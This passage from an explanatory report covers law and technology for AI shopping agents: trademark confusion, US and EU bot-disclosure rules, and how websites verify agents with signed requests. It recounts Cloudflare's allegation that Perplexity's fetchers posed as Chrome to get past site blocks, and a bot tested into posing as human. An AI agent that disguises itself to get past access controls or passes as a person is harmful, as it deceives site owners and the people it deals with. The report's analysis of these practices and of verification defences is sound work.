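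That appeal concerned dilution, the weakening of a famous mark without any confusion, but the economic argument applies more widely. Buyers find second-hand Beanie Babies faster if sellers can use the name. Dogan and Lemley (2007), in *A Search-Costs Theory of Limiting Doctrines in Trademark Law*, find that some defences to trademark claims unambiguously lower search costs. On this view, lowering search costs is a reason both to protect a name and to let others mention it.

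When the complaint is about confusion, the Ninth Circuit applies a test from *New Kids on the Block v. News America* (1992). A business may use another's mark if it can't readily identify the product otherwise, takes no more of the mark than it needs, and does nothing to suggest sponsorship or endorsement. In *Toyota v. Tabari* (2010), the court applied the test to two car brokers, about the closest human equivalent of a shopping agent. They collected bids from Lexus dealers for their customers and ran the site buy-a-lexus.com. The court set aside an order barring them from using "Lexus" in any web address.

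"Works with Amazon", in plain type, should pass this test if it is true. Adding Amazon's logo probably uses more of the trademark than the agent needs, and calling the agent "Amazon-approved" claims an endorsement. But readers may take "works with" to mean either that the software can operate Amazon's pages or that Amazon has agreed to let it. If Amazon tolerates the agent but never approved it, the phrase could be true in the first sense and still mislead people who read it in the second. "Can place orders on Amazon; not affiliated with Amazon" is longer but less ambiguous.

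### A seal for loyalty

Dana also wants to know whether her agent is loyal to her, which is harder to judge than the quality of coffee. Katyal and Kesari (2020), in *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence, and the Role of the Private Sector*, describe how economists classify product qualities. Buyers can see some qualities before they pay, such as whether white crystals are table salt. They discover others only through use, such as whether a newspaper is any good. Credence attributes are qualities they may be unable to judge even afterwards, such as whether a car needed the repair.

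An agent's loyalty seems to be a credence attribute. When the coat arrives, Dana can see that it is navy and that it fits, but she can't tell that the agent passed over a cheaper one because its seller paid no fee. Repeat purchases keep Sanka's quality steady, but they don't help Dana much, since she could be satisfied with a disloyal agent for years.

Buyers tend to trust an independent third party more than the producer about such qualities, according to work that Katyal and Kesari cite. Trademark law provides for this through certification marks, which show that goods or services meet a standard. Pane gives USDA Organic and Energy Star as examples. Under the Lanham Act, the owner of a certification mark can lose its registration if it sells the kind of product it certifies, fails to control how others use the mark, lets them use it for anything other than certification, or refuses to certify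 someone who meets the standard.

These rules would suit a seal reading "acts only for the buyer". Meta could not own the seal and also award it to Muse, and the owner could not refuse it to a small provider whose agent met the standard. The same words would be much less useful as a brand name. Landes and Posner explain that the law protects a descriptive name, such as All Bran, only once the public sees it as one company's brand, because rivals need the same words to describe their own products.

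Writing the standard would be the hard part. A strict one might prohibit any payment from sellers, and Muse would fail it if Meta went ahead with its planned fee. A looser one might allow a fee as long as every shop paid the same and the agent ignored it when choosing. To check the looser version, the certifier would have to run the same shopping task many times, changing only who pays, and see whether the agent's choices changed. It would also have to repeat the tests whenever the provider updated the software, because an update could change how the agent chooses.

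### Confusion that harms nobody

Critics of search-cost theory think it has made trademark law too generous to trademark owners. McKenna (2012), in *A Consumer Decision-Making Theory of Trademark Law*, blames the theory for much of the law's expansion. He argues that search costs often have no effect on what people buy, and that it isn't clear people always want them reduced.

Lemley and McKenna made a related argument about affiliation in *Irrelevant Confusion* (2010). One of their examples is a lawsuit over the television series *Heroes*. A character put her hand into a garbage disposal whose brand name was visible for a couple of seconds, and the manufacturer sued the network, partly on the theory that viewers would think it had given permission. Even if some did, it is hard to see what those viewers lost. Lemley and McKenna would keep strict rules for confusion about who makes a product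 or is responsible for its quality. For confusion about other connections, they would require the trademark owner to prove that it affected people's decisions to buy.

Their test works well for agents. Suppose a shop wrongly believes that Shopify has approved an agent. If the shop runs its $4 check anyway, the mistake costs it nothing. If it skips the check because of the approval and 5% of the agent's orders are bad, it pays an average of $10.05 an order instead of $4, so the mistake costs it $6.05 an order. The shop's own records may show whether it skipped the check, which makes this harm easier to prove than the effect of a logo on a television viewer.

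Sheff raises a different problem, that brands can give people false beliefs that survive contrary evidence. He describes HeadOn, a headache remedy that did not work and whose advertisements mostly repeated its name. It brought in $6.5 million in 2006, not counting sales at Walmart. Landes and Posner answered an older form of this complaint, that people pay extra for branded aspirin with the same formula as cheaper aspirin. They argued that these buyers are paying for greater assurance that the manufacturer followed the formula. That is plausible for aspirin but doesn't explain HeadOn's sales.

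An agent's famous name should be more likely to mislead Dana than to mislead a shop. A shop can count how many of Muse's orders went bad and compare that number with a less famous agent's, but Dana has no similar way to measure an agent's loyalty.

Farley's *Trademarks in an Algorithmic World* (2023) makes the broadest attack, arguing that search-cost theory no longer describes what trademarks do because digital alternatives give shoppers more accurate product information more efficiently, and software increasingly makes the purchase. Marks may even misinform people by hiding who made a product. An agent's brand could do the same. If a bank puts its own name on a shopping agent that another company built and runs, the shop sees the bank's name and can't tell from it who provides the agent.

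The illustrative numbers partly support this view. If better technology cut the cost of a full check from $4 to $0.25, the break-even point would drop from about 2% bad orders to 0.1%, and only an almost perfect mark would be worth relying on. But many of the alternatives also need a stable name. Ratings and order histories are useful only if the shop can tell that today's agent is the one it dealt with last month. An agent's name may therefore remain useful as a label for its record, even if it no longer attracts customers.

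### Whether anyone can confuse a machine

Confusion is harder to define when software chooses what to buy. Suppose Dana tells Muse to buy a particular brand of coat from an authorised dealer. A shop with no tie to the brand puts the words "authorised dealer" in its page code, where only software will read them. Muse treats the claim as true and buys the coat. Dana never sees the false statement, and a court that asks what an ordinary shopper would think of the page may find nothing wrong with it.

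Pane looks to older cases about hidden uses of trademarks. In *1-800 Contacts v. WhenU.com* (2005), a federal appeals court compared an advertising-software company's hidden use of a contact-lens retailer's mark to a person's private thoughts and found no infringement. The same court wrote in *Rescuecom v. Google* (2009) that using a mark inside software doesn't automatically protect the user from liability. In *Australian Gold v. Hatfield* (2006), another appeals court let a claim stand against resellers who had put a manufacturer's marks in their sites' code to attract search traffic. That case is the closest to the coat example, although the shoppers in it still looked at the site before buying.

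Courts have mostly asked what humans perceive, so Pane proposes amending the Lanham Act. A new definition of "consumer" would include any person or entity, "human or machine", that acts on commercial information when buying. Pane would also add "or machine" after "person" in section 43(a).

The second change seems to amend the wrong words. In the section's reference to confusion about a tie with "another person", that person is the company to which the defendant falsely claims a connection. The section doesn't specify who has to be confused. Adding machines to that phrase would cover false claims of a tie to a machine, which isn't the gap that worries Pane. A court could already apply the section to the hidden dealer claim by treating Muse as Dana's instrument, as DeMott does in agency law, and holding that, through Muse, the shop deceived Dana, who had asked for an authorised dealer and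 didn't get one.

Someone would still have to prove the claim made a difference, and Pane leaves open how courts should measure a machine's impressions. Instead of a consumer survey, an expert could run an experiment, giving the agent the same task several hundred times, with the false words removed from the page in half the runs, and comparing how often it bought from that shop with and without them. This might be more reliable than asking people what they think a logo means. Testing a few agents could also cover much of the market, given how many agent orders already come from Muse. But the result would hold only for the version tested, which the provider may have replaced by trial.

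Clear labels, which won the watch case for Amazon, also work differently on software. Pane warns that a page whose photographs and layout make it clear to a person may be unclear to a program that reads only data. A program can easily read all the small print, though, including a disclaimer that most people would miss. It can't tell from reading alone whether the small print is true.

Europe faces the same problem. Piron (2026), in *Do we still need brands?*, argues that because AI filters products before the purchase, trademarks work less well as shorthand for origin and quality, and new openings for unfair competition appear. Piron wants lawmakers to clarify who is liable, keep marks visible to shoppers and rethink the model of the consumer that courts use. Piron also observes that human perception still matters after the purchase. Dana will read the label when she opens the parcel, and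 she will have to send the coat back if it isn't what she asked for.

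## Which laws make a bot say that it is a bot, and which make it say whose?

Trademark law can punish an agent for using a false name, but it doesn't require an agent to give a name. Since 2019 several legislatures have required software to identify itself as software when it deals with people, and much older rules on advertising and telephone sales require the sender of a message to name the business behind it. The old and new rules seldom require the same disclosure. In most places a chatbot can comply with the newer laws without saying whose it is. The main US telemarketing rule requires a sales caller to name the seller, but not to disclose that its voice is synthetic.

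### Bot labels in California, Utah and Maine

California's BOT Act came first, in 2018, and it is narrow. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it unlawful to use a bot to deal online with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The user must also intend to deceive that person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Suppose a shop's chatbot calls itself Emma and correctly tells a shopper that a navy coat is wool. The shopper may well think Emma is human, but the shop has a good defence because it told the truth about the coat. It loses that defence if Emma invents another customer who is about to buy the last one. A clear and conspicuous statement that Emma is a bot protects the shop under this act in both cases, but it does not protect the shop under the general law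 on false advertising.

The act defines a bot as an automated online account where all or substantially all of the actions are not the result of a person, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026). That fits a fake social media profile better than it fits Muse working inside an account that Dana also uses herself. But the act's definition of "person" includes companies, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), and the act covers purchases as well as sales, so a buyer could break it by using a bot to deceive a shop.

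AB 410 would have widened the act by requiring any autonomous bot that a reasonable person could take for a human to disclose what it was at first contact and to answer truthfully when asked, whatever its user intended. The bill passed the Assembly 77 to 2, but a Senate committee held it in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). The governor signed a narrower bill, AB 1609, this autumn, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) reports. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) requires large businesses to disclose that a customer service chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. If a customer asks for a human, the business must also make a good-faith effort to connect them to one within 15 minutes, or else offer an appointment within one business day.

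In Utah, a shop usually has to disclose that it is using AI only if a customer asks. The state's 2024 act required disclosure when a consumer asked, and required licensed occupations to disclose without being asked, according to Mondaq's *New Utah AI Laws Change Disclosure Requirements and Identity Protections*. Two further bills narrowed these requirements, according to Gluck (2025) in *Overview of Utah’s 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), the shopper must clearly and unambiguously ask whether she is dealing with a human or AI. "Am I talking to a real person?" should count. Licensed professionals have to volunteer the information only in high-risk interactions, such as those that collect health data or give financial advice. The 2025 act also rules out the defence that generative AI made the unlawful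 statement, which is close to what Air Canada argued in *Moffatt*.

Maine's law is the simplest of the three. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) bars anyone from using a chatbot "or any other computer technology" to trade with a consumer in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless they clearly notify the consumer that it isn't. This duty applies whatever the shop intends and whether or not the shopper asks. Emma's human name and chatty manner could be enough to trigger it. A violation counts as an unfair trade practice. The section sets no penalty amount, but *Maine's New AI Transparency Law*, by the consultancy CompliancePoint, puts penalties at up to $1,000.

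| Law | Who must disclose | No duty or no liability if | Highest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California BOT Act | Whoever uses the bot | The user doesn't intend to deceive, or labels the bot | $2,500 per violation, through the state's unfair competition law | In force since July 2019 |
| California AB 1609 | Businesses with revenue above $500 million | Customers are unlikely to be misled, or the channel is for businesses only | $5,000, then $10,000 for each further violation | Starts on January 1, 2027 |
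| Utah's 2025 act | Suppliers in consumer sales, and licensed professionals | Nobody asks a supplier, or the bot discloses at the start and throughout | $2,500 per violation | In force since May 2025 |
| Maine's 2025 act | Anyone using a chatbot to trade with a consumer | No reasonable consumer would be misled | $1,000, according to CompliancePoint | In force since September 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | The provider of the AI system | The AI is obvious, or the law authorises the system for fighting crime | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force since August 2, 2026 |

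Utah's 2024 act is due to expire in July 2027, but the repeal clause doesn't name the chapter that contains the disclosure duties. None of the state laws requires the bot to name the company that runs it or the person it acts for.

### The European duty to name the principal

Unlike the state laws, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act puts the duty on the company that provides the system, which must design it so that people are informed that they are interacting with AI. This matters when the business using a bot would rather not disclose it, perhaps because it fears that buyers will react badly. In 2024 *Wired* tested a customer service voice bot from Bland AI and easily got it to pose as a human, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. State law would apply to a clinic or shop that gave the bot such an instruction, while Article 50(1) would also apply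 to Bland AI for building a bot that would follow it.

The article's text covers only the fact that the system is AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) go further and state that providers must design agents to disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". Their examples include booking, correspondence, negotiation and purchases. They give the reason that people need to know where a message comes from, who delegated authority, and who is accountable for the consequences.

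This duty was added late. The draft that the European Commission (2026) published for consultation in May required an agent to disclose only that it was an agent, wherever it was likely to meet a natural person. Conventus Law thought even that stretched the AI Act, noting that the Act never uses the word "agent".

A provider fined for leaving out the principal's name could simply answer that Article 50(1) doesn't mention principals. The guidelines are, by their own terms, not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The argument for the Commission's reading is that "this is an AI" tells people little when the AI is passing on somebody else's offer. But the legislators could have required agents to name their principals in the article, and they didn't. The duty to label an agent as AI therefore has a much firmer legal basis than the duty to name its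 principal.

It is also unclear how much the agent has to disclose. Say a shopper in Lyon has her agent write to the owner of a second-hand coat. If the agent says "I'm an AI agent acting for a private buyer", she is an unidentified principal under agency law. The guidelines refer to "the person", which suggests her name, but they don't discuss whether a private individual has to reveal it just to ask about a price. A provider could reasonably have the agent call her a private buyer at first and give her name once the two sides are about to agree.

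According to the guidelines, disclosure in a notice buried in terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is a machine-readable mark that people can't perceive. If a human is reading the agent's messages, even a reliable tag in the web traffic doesn't satisfy Article 50(1). A single prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but the agent must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks.

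Under the guidelines, the exception for obvious cases applies only when an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with a bot. The guidelines don't accept that people will recognise a chatbot just because they know chatbots exist. The exception covers professional developers using a coding assistant, but generally not shoppers using a help desk.

### Older rules that name the business behind a message

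Article 6 of the EU's E-Commerce Directive, adopted in 2000, covers commercial communications, which are messages designed to promote someone's goods, services or image. Recipients must be able to recognise these messages as commercial and identify the person or company on whose behalf they are sent. The article doesn't distinguish between a human sender and a program. If Emma recommends the navy coat on the shop's own website, the shop's name at the top of the page is probably enough. If an independent shopping assistant recommends it because the coat's maker paid, the maker must be identifiable too. The directive excludes recommendations that somebody produces independently, particularly without payment, so an assistant that picked the coat on its merits would not have to disclose anything under this article.

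Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act has more detailed requirements. An online platform that displays an advertisement must let each user see, in real time, that it is an advertisement, on whose behalf it appears, and who paid for it if that is someone else. The platform must also explain the main criteria it used to choose the audience. A marketplace whose built-in assistant includes a paid advertisement for a coat in its answers should have to disclose all of this.

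The article fits less well when an assistant belongs to no marketplace, a situation that agents make common. The act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, and an assistant that composes an answer for one person may not meet that definition. The act also defines an advertisement as something a platform shows in return for payment specifically for promoting it. Meta plans to charge shops a fee when Muse helps complete a sale, which could arguably be payment for either promotion or order processing.

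In the other situation, an agent reads the marketplace for a shopper. The marketplace labels the coat as sponsored, and the agent reads the label but leaves it out of its summary. The marketplace has complied with Article 26, but the shopper never learns that the maker paid for the coat's position. Whether the agent's provider has broken any law then depends on the general rules against misleading consumers.

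In the United States, the nearest equivalent is the Federal Trade Commission's Telemarketing Sales Rule, which dates from 1995. On an outbound sales call, the caller must promptly disclose who the seller is, that the purpose is to sell something, and what is for sale. This duty also covers call centres working for other companies, which must name the company they are selling for. A company that replaces its call centre with an AI agent must still have the agent name the seller, but the rule doesn't require the agent to say it is software. The rule generally doesn't apply to text chats or emails, and most calls to businesses are exempt.

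The Federal Communications Commission partly filled this gap for voice calls in 2024 by ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the federal law on robocalls. Callers therefore generally need consent, and an artificial-voice message must begin by identifying the business responsible for the call.

One Californian rule on automated calls requires disclosure of both the business behind the call and any artificial voice. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an automatic dialling device may play its message only after a live human voice has given the business's name, address and telephone number, asked for consent, and warned the person if the recorded voice is artificial. A fully automated call can't comply, because a human has to speak first. But the rule concerns prerecorded messages, and a court might decide that an agent that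 generates its sentences during the call isn't playing one.

### Three messages

Dana lives in Ohio, which is not one of the three states above. The table shows what the senders of three messages would have to disclose if she lived in each of these places instead. In the first message, a shop's chatbot tells her that the navy coat is nearly sold out. In the second, her agent asks a man selling a used coat whether he would take $90. In the third, her agent asks a shop's sales bot the same question.

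| Law | Shop's bot to Dana | Dana's bot to a human seller | Dana's bot and a shop's bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| California BOT Act | That it is a bot, if the shop means to deceive her | That it is a bot, if Dana means to deceive him | Probably nothing |
| California AB 1609 | That it is a bot, if the shop is large enough and she might be misled | Nothing | Nothing |
| Utah's 2025 act | That it is a bot, if she asks | Probably nothing | Nothing |
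| Maine's 2025 act | That it is a bot, if she might be misled | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU AI Act and guidelines | That it is AI and acts for the shop | That it is AI and acts for Dana | Nothing, if no person is meant to see the exchange |
| E-Commerce Directive, Article 6 | Who the shop is | Nothing | Who the shop is, when its bot promotes something |
| Telemarketing Sales Rule | Who the seller is, if the message is a sales call | Nothing | Probably nothing |

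A shopper in Maine or the EU is best protected from the first message, because the duty to disclose the bot doesn't depend on her suspicions or the shop's motives. Utah's law helps least the shoppers who need it most, those who fully believe Emma is human, because they have no reason to ask.

The seller of the used coat is much worse off, although he may be a private person with no more expertise than Dana. Maine's law protects consumers, and he isn't one in this sale. AB 1609 covers only a business's own customer service. Under California's BOT Act, he would have to prove both deceptions that the act requires. If Dana's agent passes as human but is authorised to offer $90, the offer is true and his claim would probably fail. If the agent falsely claims to have found an identical coat for $80, he has a case, although a court would have to decide whether Dana or Meta "uses" the bot and which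 of them had the required intent.

Under Utah law, a seller has only a weak textual argument that a buyer's bot must say it is a bot when asked. The state's act gives any "individual" the right to ask in connection with a consumer transaction, and its consumer sales law defines suppliers broadly enough to include brokers who regularly take part in such transactions. A shop assistant who gets a message from Muse and asks whether it is a bot might claim that Meta is such a broker and owes an honest answer. But the act defines generative AI as a system designed to converse with a consumer, and it was evidently written with sellers' bots in mind. The private owner of the used coat couldn't make even this argument if his sale to Dana doesn't count as a consumer transaction.

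Only the European rule clearly covers a buyer's agent. Dana would have no duty under it, because Article 50(1) applies to providers. Although she was shopping for herself, her agent's provider couldn't use the act's exclusion for personal use, which covers the person using a system and not the company that supplies it. Under the guidelines, an agent has to disclose that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a natural person, including one who represents a legal entity, such as a clerk answering for a company.

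The third message falls outside nearly all of these laws. The EU guidelines exclude calls between AI systems whose outputs are not intended to reach a person, and AB 1609 defines a customer as a natural person and exempts channels reserved for business-to-business communication. Under the BOT Act, it would be hard to prove an intent to mislead the shop about the bot if nobody there was ever going to read the message, even though the Act's broad definition of "person" might cover the shop as a company. The E-Commerce Directive is the exception, because Article 6 applies to promotional messages and doesn't specify who or what has to read them. When the shop's bot offers a discount to Dana's agent, the shop should still be identifiable. Her agent has no equivalent duty because it promotes nothing.

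An order that Muse places through a shop's ordinary web pages is closer to this third case than to the second, because nobody at the shop talks with the agent, even if a warehouse worker later reads the packing slip. Most agent orders in Forter's network arrive this way, so the bot-disclosure laws probably don't cover most current agent purchases. The shop has to find out some other way whether the order came from Dana or from software.

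### Who enforces these laws

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have announced a case under the BOT Act, Utah's disclosure rules, Maine's act or Article 50(1). This means little for the European article, which has applied for only four months, but the BOT Act has been in force for more than seven years.

The act's wording partly explains this. A prosecutor has to prove what the bot's user intended, and has to sue under the state's general law on unfair competition because the act creates no enforcement powers of its own. AB 410 would have given the attorney general and local prosecutors express authority to sue. AB 1609 does so for customer service chatbots, but it rules out private lawsuits, so a misled customer can only complain and hope that a prosecutor takes up the case. A more basic problem is that the people with the best grounds for complaint never noticed that they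 were talking to a bot.

Europe's rules have larger penalties and a regular system of supervision. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of Article 50. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the EU's AI Office takes over when one company provides both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. The AI Office would therefore supervise Muse if Meta offered it in the EU. Anyone affected can file a complaint. The EU recently delayed Article 50's requirement to mark AI-generated content, but only for systems already on the market and only until December 2, 2026. The delay did not apply to the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

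Federal action could block American state laws on AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order instructing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and California enacted AB 1609 nine months after the order. The AI AGENT Act, a federal proposal, is still a draft.

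### The free-speech objection

A company could also challenge a bot-disclosure law under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Lamo and Calo (2019) made the fullest case for caution in *Regulating Bot Speech*. They concede that a short label looks harmless, since it censors nothing and doesn't reveal who runs the bot. But they warn that if an account denies being a bot, the authorities may have to identify the person behind it to check, which could expose anonymous human speakers. They add that platforms and other governments could use the labels to filter out automated speech, including satire and art, and that a law covering all bots would catch many that do none of the harm lawmakers cite to justify it.

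The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised a similar objection to AB 410. It argued that requiring labels on all bots, not just deceptive ones, serves no significant public interest, and that a chatbot reciting pre-written answers is a person's speech delivered by a program. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered that the bill left bots free to discuss any subject, and that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements. It also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that the link between a system's output and a human's protected expression may weaken as the technology makes more of the decisions. The committee admitted that some bots might follow a person's message so closely that the label would burden that person's rights.

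The First Amendment objection is much weaker in commerce than in politics or art. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising, and since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) the Supreme Court has let states require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about what they are selling, as long as the burden isn't undue. "This is an automated assistant" is plainly factual. Lamo and Calo's worry about unmasking is also smaller here, because a shop eventually has to reveal who it is to get paid. The closest precedent may be *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). The Court struck down a law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities, but said a state could require fundraisers to disclose their professional status.

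Requiring a bot to name its principal is more intrusive than requiring it to say that it is a bot, and how intrusive depends on who the principal is. Sellers have had to name themselves on sales calls for three decades, but a buyer like Dana can walk into a shop, ask about a coat and leave without giving her name. A law that made her agent name her with every enquiry would take away that anonymity, so a legislature would need a better reason for it than the shop wanting to know who she is. The case for requiring her name is stronger when she orders on credit, because the shop needs to know who will owe it the money.

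## How can a website tell which company's agent is calling?

Where no law makes an agent identify itself, a shop has to work out from the web traffic whose software is on its pages. Every request to a website starts with a few lines of information called headers. One of these, the user-agent string, identifies the software making the request. Chrome on a Mac sends a different string from a search engine's crawler, for example. But the sender can put anything in the string, so a criminal's script can identify itself as Muse, and Muse can identify itself as Chrome.

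### Names, addresses and behaviour

Even an honest agent may have trouble identifying itself in the user-agent string. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent driving a Chromium browser may need to name Chromium so that pages display properly, even though it also aims to tell the site that it is an agent.

Sites therefore also look at the IP address, the number the network uses to send back the reply. Faking an address is much harder than faking a name, because the reply goes to the address's real owner. Some providers publish lists of the addresses their agents use. However, many agents run on rented cloud computers, whose addresses belong to the cloud company, and there is little to link an address to the provider currently renting it. Dedicated addresses are expensive and may come with a bad reputation from a previous owner. A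 provider could instead agree on a password with individual sites, but it could not do this with every shop on the web.

The remaining method is to examine the visitor's behavior and technical details of its browser and connection. Visa's product chief, Forestell (2025), writes in *From bot to buyer* that merchants have spent decades tuning fraud systems to catch activity that doesn't look human, and that shopping agents often trigger them. The systems still can't identify whose agent it is.

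All three methods work worst on an agent that runs inside the user's own browser. If Dana installed one, its requests would come from her home IP address, with her cookies, her login and a genuine Chrome user-agent string. These signals would all be accurate, because the browser is Dana's. If the agent also clicked at a human pace, the shop would have almost no way to detect it.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

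A dispute in August 2025 showed how much websites have to guess about which company's agent is calling. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers (Corral, Singhal and colleagues, *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*). Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their pages after they had blocked both of its declared crawlers.

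Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, used a robots.txt file to ask bots to stay out, and added rules blocking Perplexity's declared crawlers. It then asked Perplexity about the sites and got detailed answers about their content. According to Cloudflare, once a site blocked the declared crawler, requests arrived labeled as ordinary Chrome on a Mac, from addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Cloudflare counted 3 to 6 million of these requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million under Perplexity's own name. In the same test, ChatGPT stopped crawling when the site disallowed it. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised traffic.

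Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) responded that the company's assistant isn't crawling, because it fetches a page only when a user asks a question that needs it, and that Google's user-triggered fetchers also put the user's request ahead of robots.txt. It also said that Cloudflare had counted the wrong traffic, and that the 3 to 6 million requests came from BrowserBase, a service that runs cloud browsers for other companies. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day.

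If that figure is right, more than 98% of the disguised traffic that Cloudflare attributed to Perplexity came from somebody else. Cloudflare described its method only as a mix of machine learning and network signals, so outsiders can't verify the number. The test domains are better evidence because they don't depend on the total volume of traffic. Perplexity's answers contained material from pages that had blocked it. Perplexity's point about user requests might justify ignoring robots.txt, but it doesn't explain why a request would use Chrome's name to get past a block on Perplexity.

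### A signed request, step by step

A cryptographic signature removes much of this guesswork for agents that want to be recognised. The provider creates two linked keys, a public key that it publishes and a private key that it keeps secret. Software with the private key can sign a piece of text. Anyone with the public key can then check that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the text since, but can't use the public key to sign anything.

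HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421) is an internet standard for signing parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth applies it to bots and agents. In May 2025, a Cloudflare engineer announced the first drafts of Web Bot Auth to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards (Meunier, 2025).

Suppose Dana's agent came from an invented provider at agents.example and asked a shop for the page with the navy coat. In simplified form, the request would look like this:

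| Line in the request | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `GET /coats/navy-wool` | The page the agent wants |
| `Host: coatshop.example` | The shop's site |
| `User-Agent: Chrome` | The browser the agent is using, without proof |
| `Signature-Agent: agents.example` | Where the provider publishes its keys |
| `Signature-Input: method, site, page, signature-agent` | The parts of the request that the agent has signed |
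| `created=12:00:00, expires=12:01:00` | When the signature is valid |
| `keyid=NFcWBst6` | Which of the provider's keys to use |
| `nonce=83fa07` | A random value for use only once |
| `tag=web-bot-auth` | The scheme the signature belongs to |
| `Signature: jdq0SqOw` | The signature itself |

The check then goes as follows:

1. Before any of this, the provider has put its public keys in a file at a fixed location on its own domain.
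2. The agent chooses which parts of the request to sign, computes the signature with the private key and sends everything to the shop.
3. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare working for it, fetches the key file over an encrypted connection, unless it already has a recent copy.
4. It picks out the right key, rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature. If someone has redirected the request to another page or shop, the check fails.
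5. It checks that the current time is between the two times given.
6. It looks for the nonce among those it has seen recently and refuses a repeat. Web Bot Auth leaves this step optional.

The shop has to remember which address each key came from. Otherwise a criminal could publish a key at his own address, let the shop fetch it, and then sign a request with that key while naming agents.example as the provider. The shop would find the signature valid and attribute the request to agents.example. The real provider couldn't detect this, because the shop would never have fetched the provider's key file.

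The signature protects only the parts of the request that the agent signs. Under Meunier and Major's draft, the agent must sign at least the name of the site. If it signs only that and its own address, anyone who obtains the request can reuse the signature for any page on that site until it expires. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. The details of an order, such as the colour of the coat, are usually in the body of the request. The signature covers the body only if the agent adds a short fingerprint of it and signs that too, which the draft doesn't require. In a dispute over a black coat, the shop could therefore have a valid signature that doesn't prove which colour the agent ordered.

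Stolen keys are another weakness. The provider can remove a stolen key from its file, but shops may keep accepting the key until their saved copies of the file expire, and the provider has no way to warn them sooner.

Web Bot Auth could have helped with part of the Perplexity dispute by letting a site separate Perplexity's share of BrowserBase's traffic from everyone else's. A request can carry two signatures, one from the agent and one from the cloud browser that forwards it. This works only if both companies sign. An agent can hide by leaving its signature off, and Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature doesn't show that the sender is automated, human or evading anything.

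Signing is also awkward for an agent that runs in Dana's own browser. If the provider stored its private key on every user's computer, a dishonest user could copy the key and sign anything with it. The provider could instead keep the key on its own servers and sign each request there, but it would then have to be sure that the signature request came from its agent and not from another program on the computer.

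### What Visa's protocol adds

A valid signature from agents.example does little for a shop that has never heard of agents.example. Card networks offer to fill this gap by vouching for agents. In October 2025, Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with Cloudflare and aligned with Web Bot Auth (Visa, 2025).

An agent first has to register. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that Visa then lists the agent's public key in a directory, and the shop checks the agent's signature against that directory. Mastercard keeps its own directory for Agent Pay, which also builds on Web Bot Auth. Both networks require the nonce that Web Bot Auth leaves optional. They also require a tag that shows whether the agent is there to browse or to pay, so a shop could let all registered agents browse but reserve checkout for those with the payment tag.

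The protocol can also carry information about the customer. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) lists email addresses, phone numbers and loyalty numbers, which the agent passes on if the consumer consents. It also lists a reference that identifies a card the shop already has on file. These details would help in the case of Dana's coat, where a single-use card number hid from the shop that she was a returning customer.

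The signature proves that a registered agent claims to be there to pay on Dana's behalf. It doesn't prove that she gave permission, because the agent signs with its provider's key and Dana signs nothing. Visa therefore overstates what the signature does when it writes that a merchant can use it to verify that the agent "has the user's permission to act". The shop may still reasonably believe the agent's claim, because Visa approved the agent and could presumably remove it for lying.

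Cloudflare offers to verify the signatures before requests reach the site, so the shop doesn't have to. Lohe and Allen describe a planned setting that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past a shop's other bot filters. Forestell argues that only a shared standard of this kind can work, because more than 175 million places accept Visa and they can't each build a connection to every AI company.

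### Linking a key to a checked company

Visa's directory covers agents that shop with its cards. The Agent Name Service (ANS) is a proposal for a more general registry, based on the domain name system that links web addresses to computers. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company whose payment agent has to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker has registered a domain that looks like the supplier's and obtained a valid website certificate for it. The payment agent can't tell the attacker from the supplier, because the most common type of certificate proves only that its holder controls the domain.

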